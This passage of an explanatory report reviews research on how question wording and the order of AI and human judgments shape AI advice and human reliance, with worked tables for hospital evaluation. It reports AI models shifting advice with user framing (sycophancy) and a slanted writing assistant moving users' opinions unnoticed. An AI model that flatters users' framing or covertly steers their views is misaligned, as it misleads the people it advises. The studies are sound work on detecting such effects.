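The tasks differed more than the shared word "framing" suggests. In one of Ge and colleagues' gain versions, the model chooses between an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. These are different problems, not two descriptions of one. A model that wants the best average result should take the gamble in the gain version, for an average of 4,000, and accept the certain loss in the other, because the gamble would lose 4,000 on average. The consistency score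 reflects this:

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is how often the model picks a given option. A model that always switches scores 1. In the disease problem, by contrast, a consistent model makes the same choice both times.

| Study | What changes between versions | Does arithmetic settle the choice? | Result for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The chance of success or of failure | No, the costs and the user's preferences are missing | About a third of recommendations changed |
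| Chandramouli and Gernand | What is saved or what is lost | No, the averages are equal or depend on an unknown chance | None tested |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | The same outcomes as gains or losses | No, the averages are equal | None tested, only Jev |
| Ge and colleagues | Winning money becomes losing money | Yes, if the aim is the best average result | Largely insensitive |

A likely explanation is that reasoning models do the arithmetic when it settles the question, so the wording has little influence. When the answer depends on judgment, as advice about a friend's startup does, the wording can influence them too. To test this, researchers could give the same reasoning models the startup scenario with and without exact payoffs. Until then, the finding of Ge and colleagues is good evidence about calculable gambles but weak evidence about advice. All of these rates could also differ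 for newer models.

### Asking twice, or restating the question

The easiest check for a user is to ask the question in both wordings. Someone considering the startup could ask once about the 60 percent chance of success and once about the 40 percent chance of failure, in separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. If the answers match, this change of wording made no difference, but the advice could still be wrong. If they differ, the decision probably depends on something the question left out, such as how badly losing $8,000 would hurt the user. With a system like Jev, the user would have to compare the probabilities as well as the choices.

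People seldom do this well on their own. Leung and Urminsky had some participants run a second search about caffeine, but this didn't make the participants' final beliefs any less tied to their earlier ones. Asking people before a search to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their views worked better. It cut the difference between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on the belief scale.

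Software can restate the question instead. Zhang and colleagues' standard form is easy to apply when the user gives a probability, but many questions don't include one. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a more general procedure for testing models. The conversation is rewritten to remove leading language and the user's stance while keeping every relevant fact, and a fresh copy of the model answers the new version. Comparing this answer with the original shows the effect of the framing. Software could also rewrite questions this way before the model gives advice. For example, "I'm scared this drug will harm my father, who has kidney disease" would become a question about the drug's benefits and risks for a patient with kidney disease.

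A rewritten question has to keep relevant facts, such as the kidney disease, and the original wording may influence the model that rewrites it. Giving the answering model instructions is less reliable than restating the question. Having the model consider the opposite premise nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it can overcorrect. Bhalla and Gligorić found that one model, Claude Haiku, then leaned against users who sounded committed to their view.

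A chatbot can also answer more broadly than the user asked. In another experiment by Leung and Urminsky, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received the most relevant answer to their query, and half received one that covered several perspectives. The broader answers led to more positive beliefs about aging, and people found them just as useful and relevant. The experiment did not test whether those beliefs were more accurate.

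Neutral wording suits questions of fact better than questions about what to do. The son's fear is not evidence of whether the drug is safe, but if his father shares that fear, it should affect whether the father takes a drug with a small risk of serious harm. A chatbot could first answer the factual question using the neutral wording, then ask how much risk the father is willing to accept.

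## Why operators and designers can miss these effects

A man who asks a chatbot how effective a drug is never sees the answer he would have got if he had asked how ineffective it is. Similarly, a doctor who uses AI reads each scan either before or after seeing the AI's answer, with one list of diagnoses and one wording on the screen. If she later learns that the patient had a tumor, she knows whether her report was right, but not what she would have written if the order, list or wording had been different.

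The doctor won't learn much from experience either. In the earlier example with the stronger AI, she was right on 80.0 percent of films when she answered first and 82.1 percent when the AI did. Nobody could notice a difference of about 2 films in 100 without keeping records for both orders.

### What people notice about an AI's influence

People may still sense that advice has influenced them. In Koehler and Beauregard's second experiment with historical dates, 51 students saw an advisor's date, gave their own, and rated the advisor's influence from 0 to 10. The most common rating was 10, so they often knew that they had used the advice. But rating the advisor's influence did not detectably reduce their confidence in the advice. Students who saw the advice first, whether or not they rated its influence, thought it more likely to be close to the truth than students who had answered before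 seeing it (54.3 against 50.9 percent).

A third experiment asked 88 students for their own date and then a final one. Half the students gave their own date before seeing the advisor's. The other half saw the advisor's date first and were asked to write what they would have guessed without it. This second group's "own" dates were typically 20 years from the advisor's, compared with 55 years in the first group. The second group was also more confident in the advisor, and the closeness of their "own" dates statistically accounted for the whole difference in confidence. Yet the range of years they were judging contained the right one for only 15 of the 100 events.

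Some students may not have tried hard to set the advice aside, since nothing depended on it. They also had no evidence to return to, whereas a doctor can measure a spot again. But the result suggests that a doctor who has seen "12 mm" can't recover her own measurement just by trying to ignore the AI's.

People can also overlook a slant in what an AI suggests. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people in the United States wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested text favoring one side or the other as they wrote. Afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

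Independent raters judged that 86 percent of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. But only 10 percent of participants found the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant supported their probable view, and 30 percent did when it opposed that view.

Fewer still may have recognized the assistant's effect on them. When its suggestions matched their own view, 34 percent said it had inspired or changed their thinking, compared with about 20 percent when they did not. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. But the survey answers shifted by only about 10 percentage points, so many of those who denied any influence could have been right. Participants' failure to notice the slant is better evidence of unawareness, because raters could check the suggestions directly.

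In *Reactive Writers*, 19 people used a similar assistant and then watched a replay of their session. They had felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After the replay, this person acknowledged that the suggestions had leaned toward topics such as fake news and harassment. Another had noticed the slant while writing and tried to avoid the suggestions.

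The same researchers analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote more about the topics the assistant raised, even after the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. A company that counted only accepted suggestions would miss part of the assistant's influence.

People may also misjudge which systems influence them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers calculated that the two had equal influence. That calculation compares two different effects: the biased algorithm shifted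 people's bias by about 2 points, while the accurate one reduced their average error by about 1.6 points. The finding of equal influence is therefore less certain than the shift in bias.

### Why confidence and satisfaction are poor signals

If seeing the AI's answer first moves a doctor's reading toward it, their agreement will reassure her even though her reading wasn't independent. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier research in which people in AI-first workflows felt more confident and decided faster. A hospital that surveyed its staff could mistake this for better performance. In Yan's study of trainee teachers, average confidence exceeded accuracy by much more when the AI answered first.

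Confidence is a poor way to compare two arrangements, because the order can change how sure people feel without making them more accurate. It can still help within one arrangement, for instance to pick out films that need a second reading.

Satisfaction has a similar weakness, since people may like a system because it saves them effort. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study called the AI useful for 36 percent of images when it went first and 17 percent when they did, although accuracy was nearly equal. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, nearly all the doctors who went first said the AI had made them more confident in their diagnoses, even though it had often just repeated those diagnoses. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recommends measuring people's opinions of an AI separately from changes in their decisions, because one can change without the other.

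### Four cases behind one agreement rate

Designers usually have better records than users do. Their software can store the AI's answer, the doctor's final answer, and sometimes the confirmed diagnosis. But these records don't show what the doctor would have answered without the AI.

The table shows the four ways a doctor's final answer to a yes-or-no question can match the AI's. The last two columns give invented counts for two departments, each with 100 films.

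| Initial judgment | AI's answer | Final answer | What the AI changed | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Nothing | 78 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected a mistake | 2 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Spoiled a right answer | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nothing | 9 | 2 |

On the other 10 films, the doctors in each department reject the AI's answer and are right 5 times. The two departments' records therefore look identical, with doctors in both agreeing with the AI on 90 percent of films, following it on 10 films where it is wrong, and reaching 85 percent accuracy.

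But without the AI, department A would be right on 84 films and department B on 73, so the AI adds 1 right answer in A and 12 in B. The reliance level γ, as defined by Guo and colleagues, is 0.23 in A and 0.74 in B.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticize research that infers reliance from a single AI-assisted decision. Such research counts both of the last two rows of the table as overreliance, although in the last row the doctor would have made the same mistake without the AI.

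### How measuring the initial judgment affects it

Recording the doctor's answer before she sees the AI's changes the workflow from AI-first to human-first. The hospital then learns how doctors rely on the AI in a workflow it may not intend to use.

Koehler and Beauregard warn that asking people for an earlier estimate, or for a rating of the advice's influence, may change how they use the advice. In their data, the rating made no detectable difference. They did not test the effect of asking for an estimate, but two of their experiments used the same advisor's dates and can be roughly compared. Among students who saw the advice before answering, the median distance between the final answer and the advice was 10 years for those who gave only one answer and 12 years for those who first had to write down their "own" estimate. This small difference could come from the different samples. In the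 calorie study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, asking for a first estimate also made little difference to accuracy. Neither result shows that doctors would give up a diagnosis they had entered as easily.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand. These recollections had shifted toward the assistant's side by 14 percent of a standard deviation, so asking afterwards may not recover people's original opinions.

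A hospital could instead have the same doctors read the same films without AI weeks earlier. That leaves the AI-first workflow unchanged, but doctors may remember some films, and they can read the same film differently at different times. Using a separate group of doctors avoids the memory problem but gives only an average, not what a particular doctor would have written without AI.

Repeated use of an AI can also change people's initial judgments. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered first, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased toward "sad". Before working with the AI, they chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. By the last block of trials, they chose it 61.4 percent of the time in their initial answers, before seeing the AI's answers for those faces. People who saw other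 people's answers instead showed no such drift.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* reports a similar pattern among 46 people diagnosing fictitious patients. Over time, people became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the AI's advice if the AI had learned mostly from dengue cases, and less likely if it had learned from a balanced set. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with faces.

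Working with an AI for a year may change how a doctor judges cases, so even a judgment recorded before the doctor sees the AI's answer may not show what they would have thought if they had never worked with it. The change can be an improvement, as it probably was for the people who saw an accurate risk tool in Green and Chen's study. To measure it, a hospital needs judgments recorded before it introduces the AI, and preferably also judgments from comparable doctors who continue to work without it.

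### Comparing the pair with only one baseline

Testing the AI alone takes few resources, but it doesn't show what doctors will do with the AI's answers. The AI may also answer differently in practice than it did in the test if doctors tell it their suspected diagnosis.

Many organizations test the person and the AI together, but compare the result only with unaided people. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue that a joint workflow is worth keeping only if it also beats the AI alone. They reanalyzed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI, covering 8,723 judgments in six settings. They scored each judgment with the same formula as Green and Chen. The table shows how far the clinicians' score with AI was above or below each alternative.

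| Setting | Judgments | Compared with clinician alone | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.006 | −0.018 |
| Chest X-rays, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 | −0.014 |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.019 | −0.025 |
| Chest X-rays, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.011 | −0.016 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.084 | −0.021 |
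| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 | −0.033 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. The gain over clinicians alone was statistically clear in only four. A hospital that compared assisted doctors only with unassisted ones would have called the melanoma system a success without learning that the AI scored higher on its own.

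The six settings are not six independent studies, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once. The score also rewards well-chosen probabilities, so a clinician who makes the right diagnosis but states a rough probability loses points. A higher average for the AI doesn't mean that it does better on every kind of case. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people improved on the AI where it was unsure. Where the law requires a person to decide, the AI can't be used alone, but the comparison still shows how much accuracy is lost by having a person decide.

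A person and an AI can also do better together than either does alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark on which the AI agent alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone 18.89 percent, and the two together 31.11 percent. Its creators designed the benchmark for collaboration, so it doesn't show how often working together gives better results in ordinary programming.

### Small samples and long runs

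Small trials can easily miss differences of this size. Suppose a hospital's workflow is 3 percentage points more accurate than either a doctor alone or the AI alone. Suppose also that, in each of these two comparisons, one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the films. By Khosravi and Huo's formula, the hospital would need about 1,900 films, each read all three ways, for an 80 percent chance of confirming both gains. It would need more if a few doctors supplied most of the readings.

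Many experiments also give people long runs of similar cases. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues list earlier studies with 20 to 50 tasks per person, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used 50. To see whether this matters, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify occupations from 50 short biographies, with an AI's prediction in view. One in every five predictions was wrong. In their statistical model, overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points over the run in most groups, while people spent less and less time on each biography.

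Overreliance may have grown during the long run because people became tired or because they came to trust the AI. If tiredness was the cause, such experiments exaggerate overreliance among people who consult an AI only occasionally, whereas growing trust could increase it in ordinary use too. To test these explanations, the researchers split the run into ten short sessions for some participants. This made no clear difference, but participants found the many sessions annoying, and each of the four groups had only about a dozen people. Even if tiredness was the cause, a long run may be realistic for a radiologist who reads similar films all day.

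### A test for a hospital

A hospital could combine several checks, each of which supplies something its ordinary records leave out.

| Part of the test | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly choose AI-first or human-first for each film | Which order gives more accurate final answers | Software for both orders, and some films read in the worse one |
| Have doctors read a random sample without AI | Whether the AI improves on the doctors | Expert time |
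| Save the AI's answer before it receives the doctor's | Whether the pair improves on the AI | Little beyond computing |
| Swap equivalent wordings | How many decisions depend on the wording | Extra doctors and repeated AI requests |
| Check the AI's lists for missing good options | How often a list rules out or hides a good choice | Confirmed diagnoses or specialist review |

To compare the two orders, the hospital should check doctors' final answers against confirmed diagnoses rather than count cases of overreliance, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first has no recorded initial judgment. Having each doctor read films in both orders keeps differences in skill from distorting the result. But what a doctor learns about the AI on films she judges first may affect how she handles the films where the AI goes first. Assigning each doctor to one order would prevent this, but the hospital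 would need more doctors.

The unaided readings cost the most, so the hospital will want to use few of them. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing films at random with recorded probabilities and predicting the unaided result for the rest. The estimated gain for each film is

gain = score with AI − predicted score without AI − correction

The correction is added to the predicted unaided score. It is 0 if nobody rereads the film. If a colleague rereads it without AI, the correction is the colleague's score minus the predicted score, divided by the probability that the film is chosen for rereading. Suppose a doctor scores 0.90 with AI, the predicted unaided score is 0.80, and the film has a 20 percent chance of being reread. If it isn't reread, the estimated gain from AI is 0.10. If a colleague rereads it and scores 0.84, the correction is 0.04/0.2, or 0.20, which raises the predicted score to 1.00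 and changes the estimated gain to −0.10. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.06, which is the true difference between 0.90 and 0.84. Poor predictions make the estimates noisier but don't bias the average.

Their method rereads more of the films whose unaided result is hard to predict and fewer of those that are expensive to read. It also spends more on the harder comparison to settle, whether with the doctor or with the AI. In simulations where one comparison was much harder, the method correctly found 77 percent of the time that the workflow beat both baselines, compared with 65 percent for a standard method at the same cost. When the comparisons were equally hard, it found this 39 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the standard method.

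To test wording, the hospital could show some doctors "an 8 percent chance of a tumor" and others "a 92 percent chance of no tumor" for the same films. Separate groups are necessary because a doctor who sees both wordings may remember the film and repeat her answer. If staff also question a chatbot, the hospital should send each wording several times, because the model can answer the same question differently.

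Staff can check whether the AI's list of diagnoses included the confirmed one. If they find no omissions in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true omission rate is probably below 1 percent. Even with a low overall rate, the AI could often omit a rare disease, so staff should check dangerous diagnoses separately. Lists of treatments are harder to check because several options may be good. Before seeing the AI's list, two specialists could write down the treatments they would consider. They could then review any that the AI left out.

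Most of these checks can start with old films with known diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk. But doctors may read differently when they know they are being tested, as radiologists apparently did in the breast screening study by Sossavi and colleagues. Before choosing an order for routine use, the hospital would also have to compare the two orders on current patients, with a second reader checking the reports.
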